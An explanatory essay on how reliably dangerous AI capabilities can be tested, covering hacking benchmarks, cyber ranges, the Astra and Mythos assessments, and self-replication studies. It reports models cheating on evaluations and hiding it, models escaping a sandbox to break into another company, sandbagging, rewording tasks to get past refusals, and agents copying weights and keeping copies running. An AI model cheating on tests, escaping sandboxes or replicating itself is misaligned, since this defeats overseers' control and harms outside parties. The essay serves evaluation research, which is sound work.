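# Sorting dangerous AI capabilities by how checkable they are

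## What does it mean to check a dangerous capability?

Dangerous capabilities are abilities of an AI system that could lead to severe harm, either because a person misuses them or because the system acts on its own. Those that worry developers and governments most include breaking into computers, helping to make biological or chemical weapons, copying itself onto other machines, deceiving human overseers and carrying out long plans. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test new models for some of these abilities before release and use the results to choose safeguards. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also run tests. Some of these tests can give much more conclusive results than others.

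Suppose a model writes a program for taking over a computer, and a tester tries it on a spare machine. Within seconds, the tester can see whether the program runs on the target. That result is a ground truth, an outcome that settles whether the attempt succeeded, whoever is judging. Now suppose a model drafts a ten-year strategy for gaining control of an industry. Experts can grade it right away, but their grades may differ, and any ground truth will emerge only over the ten years. Even then, luck and competitors' moves will make it hard to tell how good the plan was, and nobody can run the decade again to check.

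### Four senses of "checking"

The word "checking" covers four different jobs:

- judging one attempt (did this program take over this machine?)
- showing that a model has an ability, or ruling it in
- showing that a model lacks an ability, or ruling it out
- showing that the ability would cause harm in the world.

Hacking is easy to check when evaluators want to judge a single attempt or show that a model has the ability. They can run the model's program on a test machine, and if the program breaks in, the model can write such a program. The test doesn't show whether the model could get past a bank's defenders, and if the program fails, the next one might still work.

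*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats a model's skill as a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm. A good explanation of uranium enrichment is not enough for a reader who has no centrifuges, but it could matter more to a state that has them and is short of specialists. To judge danger from a test score, a tester therefore has to specify who would use the model, what they already have and what stands in their way.

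### Wei's five properties and "verifier's law"

A good account of what makes an attempt easy to judge comes from Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Wei, an AI researcher, starts from the fact that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to check. With other tasks it is the reverse: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. A task is easy to check, on Wei's account, to the extent that it has five properties:

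1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: one can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: one can rank solutions from worse to better, instead of only passing or failing them.

Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases lets a reviewer check code without reading it line by line.

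Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The argument is based on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Anyone who can check answers automatically can also reward them automatically, and so has a training environment. When the five properties hold, the model can take many learning steps and learn a lot from each. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes the same argument and expects AI progress in creative and strategic work to lag behind progress in mathematics and code.

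The mechanism is plausible, though "law" is a strong word for it. Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also points out that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Progress on tasks that nobody could turn into a benchmark would therefore hardly appear in this evidence, however fast it was. We also can't tell from a rule about training alone which dangerous abilities grow fastest.

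### Five questions for grading a hazard

Training needs enormous numbers of cheap checks. A safety tester can manage with far fewer and doesn't need a continuous reward, but some of the most informative tests would be crimes. The checkability of a dangerous ability (many writers say "verifiability") is how cheaply, quickly, safely and reliably one can find out whether an AI system has it. One can grade checkability by asking five questions.

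1. Is the outcome clear? *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on testing AI with realistic tasks, separates two ways of failing here. Sometimes the goal itself is vague, and sometimes the goal is plain but it is hard to tell whether anyone reached it.

2. What does one check cost in time and money? A computer can mark a quiz in minutes. Trials with human participants are so expensive that, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, running one for every model may not be feasible. The Forum is an industry body, so this is the view of the companies that would pay. Delay can matter as much as money: Anthropic (2026) reports that laboratory studies take long enough for more powerful models to be available by the time they finish.

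3. Can testers repeat it? A single failure tells them very little, so an ability that they can try only once or twice is close to impossible to rule out.

4. May anyone run it safely and legally? Nobody may make a pathogen in order to find out whether a model's instructions work. Computer tests carry risks as well. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking evaluation got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

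5. How far is the measured proxy from the harm? A proxy is whatever testers measure in place of the harm itself. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial put 153 people in a laboratory and found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multi-stage task. The written protocol and the bench work are both proxies for a weapon, and the bench work is much the closer of the two.

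The program for taking over a computer does well on most of these questions, provided the test machine is well isolated. The ten-year plan does badly on the first three and the last, even though asking for one is legal.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

Completing a task proves that a model can do it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such results as lower bounds on what the model can do. But the success has to be real. The model may have seen the answer in training, or a lenient judge may have passed a bad attempt, which is why ground truth matters so much.

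A single failure doesn't show that a model lacks a capability, because a model that succeeds one time in five will usually fail on any given try. A run of failures can be used to set an upper limit on the model's success rate. If the model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is the one-sided form of the "exact" bound that Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, traces to Clopper and Pearson in 1934.

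| Attempts, all failures | Highest true success rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 299 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A model that fails ten out of ten attempts could still have a success rate of about a quarter. If the true rate were 26%, about one in twenty sets of ten attempts would contain no successes. For larger numbers of trials, the 95% upper limit on the success rate after n trials with no successes is roughly 3/n. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) analyses this shortcut, known as the "rule of three".

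Low success rates matter because an attacker can try many times. If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts will see only failures about 60% of the time. A criminal who makes a hundred has a more than 99% chance of at least one success and, if the task is easy to check, will know which attempt worked. This is a real worry with software, but less of one where each attempt takes months in a laboratory.

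Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out when clean results are useful evidence. If a tester wants to know whether a model produces a harmful output once in 100 prompts or once in 200, a clean run of 458 prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate tenfold. If the harm is ten times rarer, so that the rates are once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies those odds by only 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. If the higher rate is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower is still half of it, even 100,000 clean prompts will not halve the odds. Kaur argues that nobody has shown that models help with weapons more often than this, but does not claim that such help is that rare.

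Better attempts help more than additional ones. Kaur uses made-up figures to illustrate this, imagining a testing campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If that campaign fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts at the one-in-a-thousand rate. To use this method on a real model, a tester would need to know both percentages, and it is not obvious how to estimate them without a model already known to be dangerous.

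### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The table assumes that attempts are independent and that the success rate stays the same across them. Thirty runs of one puzzle may amount to only one trial of hacking in general. The table also assumes that the tasks represent what an attacker would attempt, that the model isn't sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), which would make the numbers meaningless, and that the testers have elicited the model's best performance.

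Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through the prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers supply. Barnett and Thiergart give an example of how much it can change a result. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one common type of memory flaw in a 2024 test suite. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. More trials under the original set-up would not have revealed this, because the upper limit in the table applies only to the set-up that produced the failures.

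Computing budget has a similar effect. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers normally cap how many a model can use per task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model finished a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million. Finding the ceiling takes a lot of computing, because each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate, as AISI found in its work on cyber evaluations. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, concludes that a capability claim without its elicitation details is a claim about a testing configuration. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends publishing a curve of performance against computing budget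 instead of a single score. A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability if the curve has flattened than if it was still rising at the largest budget tested, though a flat curve may also reflect the test's own limits.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers cannot rule out an ability by watching a model's behaviour, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit. They allow an exception in principle for misuse, where testers need only be better than the attackers at getting the ability out of the model, and can have advantages such as versions without safety training. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers working along these lines. They match their effort to what a realistic adversary could manage, and may give the result an expiry date because outside techniques keep improving. This standard seems reasonable when the attackers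 are amateurs but doubtful when they are intelligence services. It gives no assurance about a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester thought to look for.

### Uplift and capability thresholds

For misuse, evaluators usually want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. This requires a comparison group. If half the novices in one group succeed with a model, and half in another group succeed with a search engine, the uplift is zero even if the model looked impressive.

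Developers connect such findings to action through capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their policies require stronger safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found thresholds in nine. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is an uplift threshold, which a model reaches if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the baseline from rising, as it would if each model were compared with the last. But OpenAI's policy doesn't quantify "meaningful", and the Anthropic policy that METR quotes doesn't quantify "significantly help". Both fall short of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "measurable" risk tiers.

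Testers can rarely measure a threshold directly, so they use proxies. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common kinds of assessment. The cheapest compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for one skill that experts think is holding attackers back, such as troubleshooting in a laboratory. A threat simulation has people or models carry out a large part of a harmful process with safe substitutes. It comes closest to the actual harm and costs the most, but it still removes some obstacles that a real attacker would face, because the organisers provide the laboratory, the materials and the goal.

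A developer may be unable for some time to rule a dangerous capability in or out. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its policy, in an unreleased model called Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and that the company had not yet classified the model as Critical. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model did have this ability. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Biological risk has taken longer to determine. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the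 risk was low, but that these tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous.

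## How far does a working exploit settle the question of hacking ability?

An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw in software to make a computer do something its owner never allowed. A machine can usually check whether an exploit works, which helps explain why OpenAI could settle Astra's hacking classification in under four weeks. But a working exploit demonstrates a fairly specific skill, and much of what people fear from AI hackers also involves other skills.

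### How a computer marks a hacking test

The simplest format is the capture-the-flag task. Testers hide a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, on a practice system where a model should be able to reach it only by breaking in. The model passes if it submits the right string. AISI has 96 "narrow" tasks of this kind, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience. The hardest call for ten or more years in the field, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

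In an exploit benchmark, testers tell the model about a known flaw and ask it to build a working attack. Building one usually takes several stages. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes an attacker who starts from a small error, perhaps a few bytes written to the wrong place in memory, and gains more control until they can open protected files or run their own code. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 16 automatically checked milestones for each of 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The top milestone is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any code on the target.

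A cyber range is a simulated network with a chain of weaknesses that the model must find and exploit in order. AISI has two. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and its 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. "Cooling Tower", one of the two scenarios in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Testers can count full successes and also measure partial progress by the number of steps completed.

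None of these formats requires anyone to grade the quality of the attack, but someone still has to check how the model got its result. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat on flag-based tasks. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target or probed the marking software for the answer. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often showed no sign of it.

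AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before publishing scores. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheat has inflated a published result. ExploitGym takes a similar precaution. Besides the flag, it requires an AI judge to confirm that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. Even the most mechanical tests need some judgement, because a captured flag proves only that the model obtained it, and a reader of the transcript has to establish that it did so by hacking.

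### Measuring ability in hours of expert work

A pass rate depends heavily on which tasks the testers happened to choose. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, converts pass rates into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. The calculation goes like this:

1. The institute gives each narrow task a length, which is the time that a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others.
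2. It runs each model on the tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. From the pattern of successes, it estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes.
4. It fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date. The steepness of the curve gives a doubling time.

In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models trained to reason at length first appeared. At the newer rate, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year rather than nearly threefold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even that trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it had listed no newer estimate on its blog by late October 2026.

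The trend looks fairly solid. The pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and METR's separate data on general software tasks imply 4.2 months. The horizons of the newest models are much less certain. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the institute lifted the token cap. When a model almost never fails, nobody can work out the task length at which its success rate would drop to 80%.

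This is also one reason for the cap. Without it, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. A budget of 2.5 million tokens is small (AISI allows up to 100 million on its ranges), so the published horizons are good for comparing models but understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Testers can still tell whether an attempt succeeded, but they are running out of tasks that are hard enough.

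### Attacks on simulated networks

The ranges are harder. In the same round of tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

These results show that the model has the ability, but ten attempts are too few to tell how reliable it is. The exact two-sided 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88% for 6 successes in 10, and about 7% to 65% for 3 in 10. Ten attempts are also too few to compare models reliably. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones 3 times in 10. If the two models were equally good, with a success rate near one half, a gap of three or more successes would turn up in about a quarter of such comparisons.

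The exact success rate may hardly matter to an attacker. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, so even a model that succeeds three times in ten would cost less than $300 in computing per success, on average.

More models have completed The Last Ones since. In a joint assessment with AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that four publicly released closed-weight models (whose developers keep the parameters private) had completed it, with the best two succeeding in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly reach the end on average. The joint assessment was mainly about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts, and its safeguards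 didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot had announced that it would publish the model's weights, which would let anyone run it privately.

Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. CAISI found that it reached arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. So a model can sometimes take over a simulated company without being able to write a serious browser exploit. A single "hacking" score would hide this difference. The simulated-company result is more relevant to an attacker whose targets are small and badly defended.

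### How OpenAI classified Astra

A model can meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking in either of two ways. It can find zero-days (flaws unknown to those responsible for fixing them) and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Hardened systems have extra protections against attack. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out this level, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal results. The evidence it gathered by 1 September shows how much more work is needed to reach a conclusion after a high score.

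Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting. But the flaws were old and public, so its training data could have included them, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw that the testers had supplied, then recalled another known flaw, from 2024, and used that one to run its own code. The attack was real, so the automatic check correctly registered a success, but it didn't show that Astra could build an exploit from the supplied flaw, which is what the testers wanted to know.

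OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0%. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop from 100%, because the tests differ in other ways. The newer one includes attacks on official releases of Chrome, and some of its flaws may not allow code execution at all, so a perfect score may be impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model for hacking, scored 5.5%. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, this was partly due to a limit on the number of turns, and Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's lead is therefore either sevenfold or a little over threefold, depending on which Sol score is used.

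While taking this test, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in its attacks. This is better evidence against memorisation than any percentage score, because a model can't have learned about a flaw from public reports if nobody had reported it.

OpenAI's security experts also set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system. They could supervise for safety and confirm results, but not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 subagents at once. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, and asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws and use one to gain higher privileges. As with the contaminated benchmark,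 nobody disputed that the first browser attack worked, but it took experts to notice that its target was missing some protections.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran its own evaluation using its FrontierCyber suite. The suite uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, so any success is against a real target. The table shows Irregular's results beside OpenAI's.

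| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 older flaws) | 100% | 78.5% |
| Fresh test (20 flaws from June to August 2026) | 39.0% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| FrontierCyber (226 challenges) | 38% | 15% |
| Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios | 59% | 27% |
| Irregular's tasks on evading detection | 52% | 51% |

However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets, and that it solved none of the "Elite" challenges. This is hard to square with OpenAI's account of attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, or Astra may have had more computing power at OpenAI. In any case, the Elite result is weak evidence of a limit on Astra's ability. There were only seven Elite challenges, and if they are treated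 as independent trials, seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%. The difficulty labels are also rough, since Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones.

The determination still seems right to me as a precaution, because several kinds of test supported it and some of the exploits used previously unknown flaws. But the threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. It is a matter of judgement whether those, plus Irregular's zero-days, amount to "many".

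### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Before Astra, the main dispute about AI hacking concerned Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it said Mythos had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Sceptics suspected the company was exaggerating. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that the two sides were partly talking about different skills. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate abilities, and an attacker who starts from nothing needs both.

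The evidence on exploitation was strong. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal to many observers because scores on several benchmarks were already near the maximum and some testers had only an early version of Mythos.

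The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues instead that recent models are in line with long-term trends and do not mark a sudden jump. Its example is a roughly correct forecast about a software engineering benchmark. That is evidence about programming. Epoch's index is more relevant to the dispute, although its lower bound of three months would make the jump quite modest.

Discovery was much harder to assess. Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it used records of real vulnerabilities. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This rise does not prove a leap in ability, because Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in usage credits for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on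 running them. A start-up called AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large codebase.

Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too, and that its advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious.

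Discovery is harder to check than exploitation. Once a model reports a flaw, testers can confirm it by exploiting it. They can't count the flaws the model missed, because nobody knows how many a real program contains. The curl result might mean that Mythos was no better than its predecessors, or that there was very little left to find.

A fairer test gives two models the same software and the same conditions. Irregular's later comparison comes close to this. On the same set of challenges, Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had not identified. Astra's lead was small (85.4% against 79.1%) on SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of 183 known flaws in two JavaScript engines. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public marking program could not reliably trace a crash to the flaw behind it, so it added an AI agent to audit each solution.

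### From an exploit to a damaging campaign

A criminal who wants to hold a hospital's records to ransom has to get into the network, move through it unnoticed, find the records and get paid. AISI's ranges cover the middle steps, starting after the attacker has gained initial access. They have no active defenders or defensive tools, and they don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The Last Ones was also built with a route to the goal, which a real network may not have. According to CAISI, completing it shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access and told it to attack.

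Failures on the ranges are also ambiguous. When a model stalls halfway, AISI can't tell from the model's progress alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* lists many attack skills, and exploits are only a small part of them. Others include researching a target, building and running malicious software, avoiding detection, leaving few traces for investigators and tricking people into giving up their passwords. These skills needn't improve together. In Irregular's tests, Astra scored 100% on narrow tasks in exploitation and in simulated network attacks, but only 52% on evading detection, about the same as its predecessor. The whole set has only 22 challenges, so these results are only weak evidence.

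Some of these skills are also harder to check. A test of evasion is only as good as the defences it includes, and a realistic test of deceiving employees needs people to deceive, so it has the same costs and ethical limits as other human trials. Testers can close part of the gap, and in May AISI said it was adding active defences to its ranges. I expect success rates to fall when it does, but it's unclear by how much.

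Evidence from real attacks should help here, but there is little of it. According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* has moved from hypothetical scenarios to actual incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors. Models under test have also acted against outsiders, in the Hugging Face break-in and in a separate July 2026 case described in AISI's *Incident Report*. These cases show that the danger extends beyond practice targets, but not how often attacks succeed or how much damage they do. Without a comparison group, they don't show the uplift either.

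Sceptics counter that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of benchmarks and that its release led to no catastrophe. I don't find this very reassuring, because developers have kept their models' strongest hacking abilities away from most users. Mythos Preview went to selected organisations, and OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The lack of a catastrophe in the few months since could be due to these restrictions as much as to any weakness in the models.

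Open-weight models will provide a better test because their users can remove the safeguards. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautioned that this estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

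The damage an exploit does depends partly on the defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, software makers would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. The same exploit can do little harm or a great deal, depending on how many users have already installed the fix, which no test of the model can predict.

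## Can self-replication be tested safely in a sandbox?

Self-replication, or autonomous replication, means that an AI system sets up working copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. A model that can take over a computer might use it to run such a copy. A developer can switch off a model in its own data centre, but to stop one that had spread, people would have to find and disable every copy.

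A language model can't replicate itself just by producing text. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a model normally cannot read its own weights, the numbers it acquired in training, so it cannot copy itself the way a program copies a file. But many models now work as agents, with tools for running commands on a computer. An agent with access to the file containing its weights could copy that file and start a new instance.

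The whole process is a chain, which one can divide into six links:

| Link | Sign of success in a test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Get money | Funds in an account the model controls | Whether a real bank would freeze the account |
| Get computing power | The model can run commands on a new machine | How soon the owner would cut it off |
| Get hold of the weights | The model has the complete file | Whether the developer's security would have stopped it |
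| Copy the weights across | The file arrives intact | Whether anyone would notice the transfer |
| Start the copy | The copy answers a query | Whether the copy can do everything the original can |
| Persist | The copy is still running after a set time | Whether it would survive people hunting for it |

The first five have a fairly clear pass or fail, at least inside a test environment. Persistence doesn't, because any time limit is arbitrary and the result depends on who is trying to stop the copy.

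### Testing one link at a time

RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, tests the steps of self-replication separately. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining resources, getting model weights, setting up a copy on new machines and persisting there. Some tasks require the model to pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. This standard was lenient because the model needed to succeed only once in ten attempts at each task. A model with just a 7% chance of success per attempt would do that about half the time.

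AISI has also tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping their access. AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had not seen any model spontaneously try to replicate.

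The success rate for the whole chain is hard to estimate from such scores. Suppose a model succeeds at each of six links 80% of the time. If the links are independent and the model gets one try at each, it completes the chain in about 26% of attempts (0.8⁶). To complete the chain 80% of the time, it would need to succeed at each link about 96% of the time.

If the model can retry each failed link once, its success rate rises substantially, to 96% per link and 78% for the whole chain. It can easily repeat a failed file transfer, but a bank that has caught it using a false identity may not let it try again.

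The links may not be independent either, so the six separate scores are compatible with the whole chain working anywhere from 0% to 80% of the time, even without retries. It could reach 80% if the same runs tend to succeed at every link, or 0% if every run fails at least one. Even a score of zero on one link rules out only the routes that pass through it. For example, a model that steals computing power doesn't need money to rent it.

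### Testing the whole chain

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai took the other approach and had models copy themselves from start to finish. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reports success in more than half of trials with two models. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, extended the work to 32 systems, testing each ten times. A trial succeeded if the copied model and the software that lets it act were both running on the target and answering queries. Eleven systems succeeded. Success rates were higher for larger models, rising from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion.

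Pan and colleagues' definition of self-replication requires the copy to have the same functions as the original and to keep running if the original stops. But it lets the system copy itself to a device that it can already access, and in these trials the devices were virtual ones on a single physical server. The model still had to log in, find out what software was missing and install it, but it didn't have to obtain access to a machine. This may partly explain the contrast with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested a range of subtasks and reported minimal risk.

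Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, added a break-in to self-replication testing in May 2026. Their agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy responded to requests.

| Model | Released | Successful runs, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
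| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

GPT-5.4 refused the task in 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate would be 15% if refusals counted as failures. Leaving refusals out makes sense in a test of capability, especially since Air and colleagues could get around some models' refusals by describing the task differently.

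The step-by-step records show how much a component test can miss. Opus 4.5 broke in and found the model files in all 37 runs. It then copied the weights in 86% of runs, started the software in 81% of those, and got a working copy in only 23% of the remainder, or 16% of all runs. Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from China, had to hand the copying to a second agent after taking over the target, and it did so in only 15 of the 30 runs that got that far. Separate tests that each start fresh would not include this handover.

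GPT-5.1's failures were a poor guide to how GPT-5.4 would perform. GPT-5.1 had no successes in 85 runs, so its true success rate on this set-up was probably below about 3.5%. GPT-5.4 came out four months later and succeeded a third of the time.

Claude and GPT models are closed-weight, so in these runs they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead of their own. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is therefore for copying another model. The open-weight models copied their own weights, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs. It also produced a chain of three copies across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

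That chain proves repeated copying is possible, but not that it is reliable. In the laboratory version, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first copy, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With a single try at each, it would make all three copies about once in a thousand attempts, though a copy that can keep trying would do much better.

### Anthropic's test on household devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (October 2026) studied whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

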